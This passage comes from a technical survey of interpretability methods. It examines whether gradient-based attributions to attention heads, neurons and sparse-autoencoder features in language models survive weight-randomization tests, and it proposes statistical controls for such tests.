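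Take the extreme case of L layers with h heads each, where every head in one layer outscores every head in the layer before it, in both models. If the order within each layer is unrelated between the models, the expected pooled correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{h^2(L^2-1)}{h^2L^2-1}$$

For two layers of 12 heads this is 0.75, and for 12 layers of 12 heads it is 0.99. In practice, the scores of different layers overlap, so actual values would be lower. But a pooled correlation of 0.5 between a trained and a random model could be due entirely to depth. Pooling different types of component has the same effect if, for example, MLP layers make larger changes to the residual stream than single heads.

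Some scores are zero regardless of the weights. A language model's activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. So if two 20-token prompts first differ at token 15, the activation difference Δa is zero for every component at the first 14 positions, whether the model is trained or random. In the last layer, a head's output at any position except the final one has no effect on the next-token prediction, so its gradient is zero.

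These zeros have the same effect as the black background in MNIST digits. If the same 70% of scores are zero in both models and the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute scores is about 0.96. Inactive SAE features add more zeros. Signed scores are again less affected. Summing each component's scores over positions removes the zeros that come from position.

Overlap between lists of top components can also mislead, because lists drawn from the same few layers share many heads by chance. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) compares circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two random lists of 10 heads out of 144 share 0.7 heads on average. If both lists are drawn at random from the last two layers, which have 24 heads, they share 4.2 on average, although neither contains any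 information about individual heads.

The random control groups in experiments on heads can also have this problem. For example, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) sets the outputs of more and more heads to zero, following various rankings, and measures how often the model still predicts the right next token. The five random rankings remove the same number of heads as the other rankings, but not from the same layers. A ranking might beat the random ones partly because it concentrates on layers where removing any head does a lot of damage. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the ranked heads would rule this out.

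### With random layers above it, a component keeps its activation

If the tester randomizes only the layers above the heads, each head still computes the same function. Δa therefore stays the same, and only the gradient changes. Attribution to a head is then much like attribution to a pixel, which also multiplies a fixed value by a random gradient.

The trained model's gradient is meant to filter out components that respond to the change of prompt but don't affect the answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of neurons that respond differently to two nouns but don't affect the choice of verb. A random gradient can't filter out such components, so only the change in activation distinguishes one component from another.

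Suppose the random layers produce a gradient g whose entries are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Such a gradient is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction. The score is a weighted sum of these entries, so

$$\text{score}=\Delta a\cdot g\;\sim\;N\big(0,\;\sigma^2\|\Delta a\|^2\big)$$

where ‖Δa‖ is the norm, or length, of the activation change. The mean absolute score is $\sigma\|\Delta a\|\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8 times σ‖Δa‖. Components whose activations change more between the two prompts therefore tend to get larger absolute scores. The sign is a coin flip.

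Take three heads in one layer whose activation changes have norms 10, 3 and 1. All three write to the same residual stream and have the same gradient there, so their scores are independent only if the changes are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. Assume that they are. The scores then have standard deviations of 10σ, 3σ and σ. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution, and this gives the chance that the larger change keeps the higher absolute score:

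$$P=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\|\Delta a_{\text{larger}}\|}{\|\Delta a_{\text{smaller}}\|}\right)$$

| Norms compared | Ratio | Chance that the larger keeps the higher absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 3.33 | 0.81 |
| 10 and 1 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 0.80 |

All three heads stay in order of size 62% of the time. If the trained model's absolute scores also put them in that order, the average rank correlation between the trained and random models' scores is 0.74, even though the random gradient contains nothing the model learned. For signed scores, the average correlation is zero. The arctangent also appears in Binder and colleagues' bound on how often weak activations can outweigh strong ones in a random layer.

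The probabilities in the table hold for any isotropic gradient, because the ratio of two scores depends only on the gradient's direction. They change if the heads write in similar directions. If two heads' activation changes are parallel, the head with the larger change always has the higher absolute score. The signed scores of parallel heads change sign together, so their signed ranking is either preserved or reversed. The correlation still averages zero, but any single random model gives +1 or −1. Testers should therefore run several seeds and report the spread.

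The high correlation of absolute scores in this test isn't necessarily a fault of the gradient method. Exact activation patching in the same half-random model would probably also find larger effects for the heads that change more, because a bigger change in the residual stream usually has a bigger effect on later layers. Scores that reflect this would be correct for the half-random model. But the correlation does show that a researcher could have got much of the trained model's ranking from the size of the activations, without a backward pass.

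### Averaging over prompts strengthens the effect

Researchers rarely rely on a single pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute score over many pairs so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel. With random gradients, averaging makes the ranking follow activation size even more closely. If the gradient is redrawn for each of 10 pairs, the head with norm 10 has a higher average score than the head with norm 3 more than 99% of the time, up from 81% with one pair.

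Averaging the signed scores before taking the absolute value lets the random scores cancel instead, so their typical size shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ over 10 pairs. In an actual random model, the gradients for similar prompts are probably correlated, so both effects would be weaker. But two testers running the same experiment could still get different results if they take the absolute value at different points.

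### Which norm to use

The right baseline for a neuron's attribution score is the size of its activation change times the norm of its output weights, because the size of the change alone depends on where one measures it. A neuron with activation a adds a·v to the stream, where v is its column of output weights. Its gradient is v·g, where g is now the gradient at the stream, so its score is Δa(v·g). With a random g, the standard deviation of the score is σ|Δa|‖v‖. *NEAT* (2025), a paper on finding the neurons behind a concept, includes nearly this product among its baselines, along with activation size alone and weight norm alone. It uses the activation on one text, whereas attribution patching would need the change between two.

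Activation size alone can be misleading because its scale is arbitrary. In many recent models, the MLP multiplies two branches together, and Li and Shen show that scaling up one branch and scaling down the output weights by the same factor doesn't change what the MLP computes. Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its output weights would double |Δa| but leave both the attribution score and |Δa|‖v‖ unchanged. A head's activation before its output matrix has the same problem, because the output matrix can undo any invertible change of coordinates there. The norm of what the head writes to the residual stream doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

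Cascading randomization adds a complication, because a component low in the network may have trained layers between it and the random ones. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the stream at the boundary with respect to the component's activation. The score is then

$$\Delta a\cdot(J^{\top}g)=(J\,\Delta a)\cdot g$$

with a standard deviation of σ‖JΔa‖. The absolute scores now tend to rank components by how strongly they affect the stream where the random layers begin, to a linear approximation. This is something the model learned, so part of the similarity is legitimate. To measure the effect of activation size alone, the tester should start randomizing directly above the layer that contains the component.

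There is some evidence on how much the two rankings can differ in a trained model. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) compares a gradient-based method for finding the neurons that store a fact with a baseline that uses the plain activation. Both pick about four neurons per fact. For two facts about different relations, the baseline picks an average of 1.92 neurons in common, and the gradient method picks 0.09. The gradient evidently adds information specific to the fact, but the low overlap doesn't show that the method picks the right neurons, since random choices would hardly overlap either. The change in activation between two matched prompts is a stronger baseline than the plain activation, because subtracting removes activity common to both prompts.

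### The direct path to the output

A component's output stays in the residual stream until the unembedding, the last matrix, converts the stream into logits. Randomizing all the layers in between doesn't block this direct path, and some methods score only this path. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) computes a direction d, the difference between the unembedding vectors of two candidate answers, and scores each head by the dot product of d with what the head writes at the final position. Later layers don't enter the formula, so randomizing them doesn't change the score. The score is meant to measure only the direct path, not effects that pass through those layers, so this result isn't a failure.

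Attribution patching covers both kinds of effect. If the layers above are random but the unembedding isn't, the gradient at the final position is roughly d plus a random part, apart from a rescaling by the final normalization. The score is then approximately normal with mean Δa·d and standard deviation σ‖Δa‖, so positive and negative scores are no longer equally likely. The score keeps the sign of the direct part 84% of the time if the direct part is as large as one standard deviation of the random part, and 98% of the time if it is as large as two. A signed correlation well above zero might therefore only mean that the tester didn't randomize the unembedding.

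The direct path can account for much of a component's effect. Kramár and colleagues measured the ratio of direct to total effect size for a set of MLP nodes. The median was 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect, but 0 across all nodes, because most have no direct effect. For instance, a component at an earlier position can affect the final prediction only through attention.

The ratio can be far above 1 when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. One node had a ratio of 12.2, and attribution patching had wrongly given it a low score. Suppose a node has a direct effect of 6.1 and an indirect effect of −5.6, for a total of 0.5. Randomizing the later layers replaces the −5.6 with noise, so the node's score might jump to about 6 and raise its rank. The ranking would then change because the test removed the cancellation. This shows that the trained score depended on the later layers,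 but the large new score comes mainly from the remaining trained weights, not from noise.

Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to turn the residual stream into logits at the output. Randomizing the unembedding in these models also randomizes the input vectors, which changes every activation. Both factors then change, including Δa, which the test was meant to hold fixed. To avoid this, the tester can make a separate copy of the matrix for the output and randomize only that copy.

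A fully random model that uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output still tends to favour repeating the current token, because that token's vector passes along the stream and matches its own row in the matrix. If the metric involves a token that appears at the end of the prompt, the random model may have a preference that comes from the architecture alone.

### Faithfulness ratios break down

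Circuit researchers usually measure faithfulness by asking how much of the model's response to a change of prompt the circuit reproduces. They hold every connection outside the circuit at its value on the corrupted prompt and compute

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}(\text{clean})-m_{\text{model}}(\text{corrupted})}{m_{\text{model}}(\text{clean})-m_{\text{model}}(\text{corrupted})}$$

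where m is the output metric. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The denominator is the gap between the two prompts, and it is large only if the model can do the task. A random model can't tell Paris from Rome, so its gap is close to zero and may have either sign.

Even in trained models, faithfulness scores can be misleading when the full model does only slightly better on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, or does worse. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) tested circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice exam questions. Their metric was the probability of the right answer minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, a gap of only 0.12. A circuit with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 connections scored 0.10, which gave it a faithfulness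 of 2.15. On another question, the full model scored higher on the corrupted prompt (0.39) than on the clean one (0.17). The circuit scored only 0.09 but still had a faithfulness of 1.32.

Gaps are usually small in a random model. A small circuit in such a model can be roughly described by treating the numerator and denominator as independent normal variables with mean zero and the same spread. Under that assumption, their ratio again follows a Cauchy distribution. Half of the time, the ratio's absolute value is greater than 1. The distribution also has no mean, so averaging over more random models doesn't make the result converge.

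Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative that divides the absolute difference between circuit and model by the absolute gap, subtracts the result from 1, and sets negative values to 0. This prevents values like 2.15, but under the same assumptions a random model would score exactly 0 about 65% of the time, and that score would not show whether the circuit was wrong or there was nothing to reproduce. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme values they found in trained models to the metric as well, since these appear mainly where the model's response is small. An extreme faithfulness value in a random model is therefore poor evidence against the method that found the circuit.

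Reporting the numerator and the denominator separately, in logits, is safer. Attribution scores should also be reported in logits, because a random model still responds somewhat to the two prompts. Patching one of its heads moves the logits slightly, and an accurate method should return that small effect. Rank correlations and top-ten lists discard the size of the scores, so even a random model will have ten "most important" heads. Dividing each model's scores by the spread of its logits across the vocabulary makes their sizes comparable between models. Researchers can also compute p-values by using many random models as null models.

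### A usable design

No single randomization separates all these effects, but three together come close.

| Weights to replace | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | The architecture and the prompts | How far depth, component type and position keep the pooled correlation high |
| Every layer above the one tested, and the unembedding | The activation changes Δa | How much of the absolute ranking comes from activation size |
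| Every layer above the one tested, but not the unembedding | Δa and the direct path | How much of the signed ranking comes from the direct path |

The normalization steps also have learned weights, called gains, which the tester should reset along with the layers they feed. Li and Shen note that a gain can be absorbed exactly into the next weight matrix, so leaving the gain in place keeps part of the trained matrix. If the model shares its input and output embeddings, the tester has to separate them before the second randomization.

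Twenty seeds would be reasonable, because with 12 heads per layer, averaging a layer's correlation over them reduces its standard deviation from 0.30 to about 0.07 in the fully random model. For each seed, the tester computes the correlation first within each layer and then over all layers, using both signed and absolute scores, and compares the top components with lists drawn at random from the same layers.

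The tester should also divide each score by the norm of the component's change to the residual stream, which is ‖Δa‖ for a head's write and |Δa|‖v‖ for a neuron. With an isotropic random gradient, the divided scores all have the same distribution regardless of the size of the activation change, and their expected rank correlation with the trained scores is zero, even for absolute values. If the correlation stays clearly above zero after division, activation size can't be the reason, and the tester should look for a direct path or for trained layers that were not randomized.

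The last comparison uses the trained model, with the norm alone as the baseline. The tester patches a sample of heads or neurons exactly and checks whether attribution patching predicts the measured effects better than the norm does. If it doesn't, the gradient has added nothing useful to the ranking, even if the scores changed completely in every randomized model.

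## Do gradient attributions to attention heads and neurons depend on what the model learned?

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that randomizes a language model's weights and then recomputes gradient scores for its attention heads or neurons. The search covered attribution patching and its versions for connections, gradient-based head importance, knowledge neurons and layer conductance. Such a test may exist elsewhere. It would be useful because several kinds of interpretability method, including feature attribution, can produce plausible-looking explanations for randomly initialized networks, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

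The indirect evidence suggests that rankings of heads depend on what the model learned. This evidence is much weaker on whether the gradient adds information beyond the size of the activations. Several experiments also show that a ranking can depend on the trained weights and still put the wrong components at the top.

### What the formulas predict

The best-known gradient score for heads comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), who wanted to know which heads of a trained model they could remove. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* they define the importance of head h as

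$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,a_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_h(x)}\right|$$

where $a_h(x)$ is the head's output on text x, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss, and the average runs over many texts. This is gradient times input with a head's output in place of a pixel. Researchers used the score in 2022 on OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters.

If all weights are random, every head in a layer has the same expected rank, as under any score that treats the heads alike. If only the layers above the head are random, the ranking should closely follow the size of the head's output, because the formula takes the absolute value on each text before averaging. The formula also uses the whole output, whereas attribution patching uses the change between two prompts. A head that adds the same large vector to the residual stream on every text could therefore rank high under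 random gradients, although its output carries no information about the text.

A random model's attribution scores may be larger than a trained model's. For the usual training loss, the gradient at the correct token's logit is that token's probability minus 1. This is −0.1 in a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and almost exactly −1 in a random model that spreads its probability over 50,000 tokens. A test that compares the sizes of scores as well as their ranks should use the difference between two logits as its metric, because the gradient is then always 1 at one logit and −1 at the other.

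Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, scores the connections between components. An edge runs from the output of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v. Its score is the change in u's output between the two prompts times the gradient of the metric at v's input. Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients in 2024. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over K points on a straight line between the corrupted and the clean input, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* explains:

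$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(a_u^{corr}-a_u^{clean})\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_v\, m\Big(x_{corr}+\tfrac{k}{K}(x_{clean}-x_{corr})\Big)$$

Here m is the metric and each x is the sequence of token vectors that enters the first layer. The averaging counters saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes a fully activated neuron whose gradient is near zero even though the output depends on it. A gradient taken partway along the line can still reflect that neuron's effect.

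EAP-IG's gradient averaging reduces the error from curvature, but it should make little difference when the weights are random. An average of isotropic gradients is usually isotropic too, so with random layers above u, an edge's absolute score still tends to grow with the size of the change in u's output.

The correlation between two unrelated models' edge scores also varies more than the large number of edges suggests. All edges that leave a sender share one activation change, and all edges that enter a receiver share one gradient. Suppose a model has 100 senders and 100 receivers, with an edge from each sender to each receiver. If the 10,000 scores were independent, the correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.01. But if each absolute score is roughly the size of the sender's change times the size of the receiver's gradient, and both vary equally, the standard deviation is about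 0.07, so a correlation of 0.1 would not be unusual.

The score for knowledge neurons uses integrated gradients as well, but changes only one neuron at a time. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* defines it as

$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar{w}\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's activation and P(w) is the probability of the correct answer with the neuron held at w. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals $P(\bar{w})-P(0)$, the probability lost when that neuron alone goes to zero. The exact score is therefore the effect of an intervention, and the gradient is only a way of computing it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same path for a general output metric.

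In a random model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, the correct answer has a probability of about 0.00002, so zeroing a neuron can't reduce it by more than that. A threshold fixed in advance at 0.01 would correctly select no neurons, while a threshold set as a fraction of the largest score would still select some.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) evaluates another path-based score, called conductance. It moves the whole input from a baseline x′ to the real input x and adds up the small changes in a hidden unit y, each multiplied by the gradient at that point:

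$$\text{Cond}(y)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where F is the network's output and α is the position along the path. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient instead. A unit that rises halfway along the path and then returns to its starting value gets zero from EAP-IG, while its conductance may be large.

In a plain feedforward network, the conductances of one layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). If a random network hardly responds to the change of input, its positive and negative conductances must nearly cancel, which a tester can check by summing them. The conductances of the neurons in one transformer layer don't add up this way, because the residual stream carries information around them. *How Important Is a Neuron?* found that conductance agrees closely with the effect of removing units. This is evidence that conductance is accurate,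 but it doesn't involve random weights.

### EAP-IG circuits during training

Training provides a natural version of the full randomization test, because every model starts from random weights. Each model in Pythia, a family of open language models, has 154 saved checkpoints, from step 0 (before training) to step 143,000. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran EAP-IG at these checkpoints on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

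They used four simple tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), for instance, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of top-scoring edges, up to 5% of all edges, that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

Comparing the edge scores at step 0 with those at the end would come very close to the missing test, but Tigges and colleagues don't report this comparison. They warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does the task poorly, are generally not meaningful. This is because, under the 80% rule, if an untrained model's logit for "Mary" happens to be 0.01 higher than for the other name, a circuit only has to reach a difference of 0.008, and some edges will do that by accident.

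For their main curves, they measured how far each head in a circuit performs a known function and summed the results. Name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and copy it, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Most induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. These functions evidently come from learning. But they used EAP-IG only to choose which heads to include in the sum, so the curves would probably rise even if its selection was rather poor, as long as it included some heads that had learned the function.

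The overlap between circuits is more direct evidence. Tigges and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Overlap with the final circuit fluctuated many times but tended to rise during training, as one would expect if EAP-IG responds to what the model learns. But larger circuits share more components by chance. Among Pythia-160M's 156 heads and MLPs, two random sets of 10 have an overlap of about 0.03, and two random sets of 50 about 0.19. The circuits' sizes fluctuated, so changes in size could explain part of any rise in overlap.

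Heads also exchanged roles while performance stayed steady. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 started to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped after 30 billion. Late in training, another head stopped predicting the next item in a series (such as Friday after Thursday) just as a head in layer 11 started to do so. An attribution that follows such changes will correctly have a low correlation between two checkpoints that do the task equally well.

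Even a comparison with step 0 would differ from a standard randomization test, because the final model was trained from those particular random weights. Training may build on heads that happened to be slightly useful at the start, so the initial and final scores could be correlated even if the attributions depend on what the model learned. Testers could measure this effect by repeating the comparison with a model initialized from a different seed.

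### Random controls for related methods

The closest weight-randomization control for heads uses no gradients. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) looks for heads whose weights implement a relation, such as mapping a country to its capital. It counts a head as implementing a relation if the head's weights produce the right match for at least 15% of the relation's word pairs. Similar token embeddings could create such matches without any contribution from the head, so as a control, the researchers replaced the heads' combined value and output matrices with random ones that had the same mean and standard deviation as the real matrices in the layer.

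The method's results depend on the weights it is supposed to describe. In five models, from Phi-2 to Llama-3.1 70B, no random matrix qualified. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, look for concepts in individual dimensions of the residual stream and use random sets of tokens as a control. They feed a model one token at a time and record whether each dimension is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they take 50 example tokens and look for dimensions whose sign separates these from the rest of the vocabulary. They count a concept as discoverable if its best dimension scores at least 0.75, compared with about 0.65 for random sets of 50 tokens.

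Three of the four trained language models had discoverable dimensions for all 175 concepts, and the fourth had them for 168 of the 171 that its vocabulary could represent. Every concept beat the random sets, so the dimensions respond to the concepts rather than to any 50 tokens. But the random sets went through the same trained models, so this control can't separate what training added from what untrained weights would produce. The control also doesn't test gradients. A dimension that separates animals from other words may have no effect on a given answer.

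Both methods have an advantage over attribution because they compare the model with outside facts, such as capitals and animals. A random model can fail to match those facts, in which case nothing passes a fixed threshold. A gradient ranking has no outside standard, so researchers would have to set its threshold from the scores of many random models.

Some researchers randomize the circuit instead of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beats all of its random sets. This is a fairly weak test, because a random set of edges may not form a path from the prompt to the answer, and without one it can't reproduce the behavior. The comparison also doesn't show how well the same search would do on an untrained model.

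*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of random control. Its method needs no corrupted prompt. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each head's weights on many rewordings of a task and finds the directions these gradients have in common. A head's score is its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients of its whole layer point the same way. On GPT-2 Small, the ten top-ranked heads for IOI all belonged to the circuit earlier researchers had identified.

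Zhang and colleagues compare a head's gradient directions with random directions to decide whether two tasks use the head in the same way. An untrained network would be a harder control, because prompts for two tasks may share words and structure, which would make even an untrained network's gradients similar. The consistency factor could also be high in an untrained network for this reason, especially if all the prompts end in the same word and call for similar answers.

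### How accurate are the scores in trained models?

The best evidence that attribution patching depends on what the model learned comes from comparisons with exact patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that attribution patching's top 20 heads for IOI in GPT-2 included 95% of the 20 heads with the largest effects under exact patching. A random ranking of the 144 heads would place about 3 of those 20 in its top 20. Heads in the same layer differ only in their weights, so a method insensitive to the learned weights could hardly do so well.

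A ranking of heads by the size of their activation change also depends on the trained weights, and it might find many of the same heads. The comparison doesn't include that baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the 95% is due to the gradient.

Attribution patching is less accurate in other settings. *When Attribution Patching Lies* tested 14 combinations of model and task, and measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error was between 15% and 22% for IOI, where the corrupted prompt swaps names, and between 42% and 69% for factual recall, where the corrupted prompt contains a random token. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and exact head scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.72.

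Kramár and colleagues traced the errors of attribution patching to two main causes, saturation and cancellation, and designed AtP\* to correct them. Saturation occurs in the softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores for earlier tokens into attention weights. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the first leads by 10 in raw score, which gives it 99.995% of the attention. If patching the head's query changes the lead to −10, nearly all the attention moves to the second token. The gradient on the clean prompt is only 0.000045 per unit of raw score, so attribution patching predicts a shift in attention of 20 × 0.000045, or 0.0009, when the true shift is almost 1.

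For queries and keys, AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. To avoid missing components whose direct and indirect effects cancel, it also repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time, then averages the absolute values of the results.

A randomization test would not catch these errors. Training makes a head's attention sharp, which pushes the gradient of its query towards zero. Random weights usually spread the attention more evenly, so the same query gets a different score. Attribution patching would therefore pass the test even though it misses an important head in the trained model.

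Correcting for the softmax removes only part of the error, because the rest of the network is curved too. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. A correction that uses the second derivative of the whole network raised it to 12th.

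Using more steps along the path should also remove the error, since integrating over one head's activation gives its exact effect. With ten steps, the error fell from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on IOI but only from 69% to 64% for Pythia-410M on factual recall, so ten steps can evidently be far too few.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested a simpler use of gradients, which treats a component as important if its weights have large gradients. Ye trained small transformers with 16 heads and 4 MLPs to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then replaced each component's output with its average and measured how far accuracy fell on lists longer than any in training. The rank correlation between gradient size and this drop in accuracy averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten models.

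In the sorting models, heads in the second layer often had large gradients but small individual effects, and Ye calls such heads Gradient Bloats. Heads in the last layer often had small gradients but large individual effects, and Ye calls these Hidden Heroes. The average gradient norm was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the last. Part of this difference between layers may come from the architecture, in which case that part would remain after randomization.

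The size of a weight gradient contains less information than an attribution patching score. At a single position, the gradient for a head's output matrix has the norm

$$\|\nabla_{W_O}\mathcal{L}\|=\|z\|\,\|g\|$$

where z is the activation that enters the matrix and g is the gradient at the residual stream. All heads in a layer share g, so this norm ranks them by activation size alone. Ye's full score combines many positions and also includes the value matrix, which makes it less simple. But it never checks whether a head's output points along the gradient, and attribution patching does. The poor results for sorting therefore don't carry over directly.

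They are also weaker evidence against gradients than they first appear. Removing two Bloats from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 25.4 percentage points on average, while removing two Heroes lowered it by 13.9. In another comparison, removing Bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points each, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss for one component. With four Bloats, the individual losses would add up to 12.4 points, and the ratio would be about 3.5. These heads seem to compensate for each other. Their large gradients were partly right, and removing them individually understated their importance.

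Knowledge neurons are similarly hard to interpret. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the knowledge-neuron score to one layer of 3,072 neurons on 20 prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons appeared in the lists of at least 16 prompts, although the prompts asked for answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Neurons that store individual facts should differ between prompts. The original experiments on BERT, an older language model, found almost no overlap between unrelated facts, but they selected only about four neurons per fact, which makes overlap less likely.

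Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. This is surprising because an exact positive score means that zeroing the neuron alone lowers that probability. The increase must come from interactions between the neurons, errors in the estimated integral, or negative scores among the 20. *Darkness Visible* concludes that the neurons route information and push the model towards common function words. Whatever the explanation, a neuron's high score can reflect the trained weights even if the neuron doesn't store the fact in question.

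### Gradient methods on circuit benchmarks

Researchers often judge attribution methods by the circuits they produce. MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, scores these circuits with the circuit performance ratio (CPR), the average share of the full model's performance that circuits of different sizes recover. Higher is better, and a score of 1 means the circuits match the full model's performance on average.

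*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports CPR for circuits made of heads and MLPs. Activation times a single gradient scored 1.10 to 1.26 on four tests of subject-verb agreement, about the same as integrated gradients. It scored 0.14 on all four arithmetic tasks, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20. The benefit of averaging the gradient therefore depends on the task. The paper's method, which learns which components to keep, beat every gradient method on all ten tests.

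Its highest CPR was 3.29, so its circuits scored about three times as high as the model they came from. CPR rewards this, but a circuit that outperforms the model by that much is a doubtful description of it. A method that finds good circuits can also score single components inaccurately. *When Attribution Patching Lies* tested GIM, an attribution method designed for circuit benchmarks, and found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks at predicting the effect of patching one component.

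Faithfulness measures can score the worse of two circuits higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked which one behaved better on held-out tests. For EAP-IG circuits in one group of tasks, a standard faithfulness measure scored the worse circuit higher 24.4% of the time. Replacing activations outside the circuit with average activations, instead of activations from another prompt, raised the error rate to 46.2%, close to chance.

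### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies the same activation difference by a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of the gradient. Sixt and colleagues showed that, in image classifiers, some versions of LRP lose information about the later layers because they count only positive contributions. RelP's rule for weight matrices determines whether it has this problem.

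*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* writes the version without a corrupted prompt as

$$\text{RelP}(v)=v\cdot\frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

where v is a neuron's activation and $m_{\text{replacement}}$ is the output metric of a modified copy of the model. The score is therefore an ordinary gradient times an activation, computed in a different network. If the copy keeps the original weight matrices and only simplifies the non-linear steps, the backward pass uses weights of both signs. The relevance then has no general tendency to converge to one direction, and the randomization predictions for RelP are the same as for attribution patching. If the copy drops negative contributions, RelP could fail in the same way as those versions of LRP.

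*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that RelP conserves attribution from layer to layer, but this doesn't show whether the attributions depend on what the model learned. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron whose total is 1. A signed rule passes back 3 and −2 times the neuron's relevance, and a positive-only rule passes back 1 and 0 times, so both conserve the total.

Performance on trained models can't answer this question either. In *Matryoshka attribution*, AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, scored nearly as well as integrated gradients on most tasks, but those scores don't show how AttnLRP would respond to random weights.

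Testers can check for convergence without randomizing anything by running RelP on one prompt with two unrelated metrics, such as "Paris" minus "Rome" and "he" minus "she". They would then compare the signals that reach an early layer, before multiplying by the activations. In the earlier example with the matrix (2, 1), (1, 2), two signals that start at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 after four layers. If RelP's signals are nearly parallel for most pairs of metrics but the ordinary gradient's are not, RelP has lost the information about which metric it is being used to explain.

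## Do attributions to sparse-autoencoder features depend on what the model learned?

A score for an SAE feature depends on two trained networks. The autoencoder determines which features exist and how active each one is, and the language model determines how much each one affects the output. We can therefore ask whether the dictionary of features reflects what the language model learned, and separately whether each feature's gradient score does.

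Several experiments test whether the SAE's dictionary of features depends on what the model learned. SAEs trained on random language models do about as well on common quality measures as SAEs trained on real ones, although their features are simpler. Non-exhaustive searches of arXiv found no experiment that computes gradient attributions to SAE features in a randomized language model, so for now most of the answer has to come from the formula for the attribution score.

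### How a feature gets its score

Because Marks and colleagues treat SAE features as parts of the language model's own computation, each feature activation $f_i$ has its own gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}=v_i\cdot\nabla_x m$$

where m is the output metric, x is the activation vector and $v_i$ is the feature's direction, a vector of length 1. The gradient measures how fast the metric rises as x moves in that direction. Multiplying it by the change in the feature's activation gives the attribution patching score:

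$$\text{score}_i=(f_i^{corr}-f_i^{clean})\,(v_i\cdot\nabla_x m)$$

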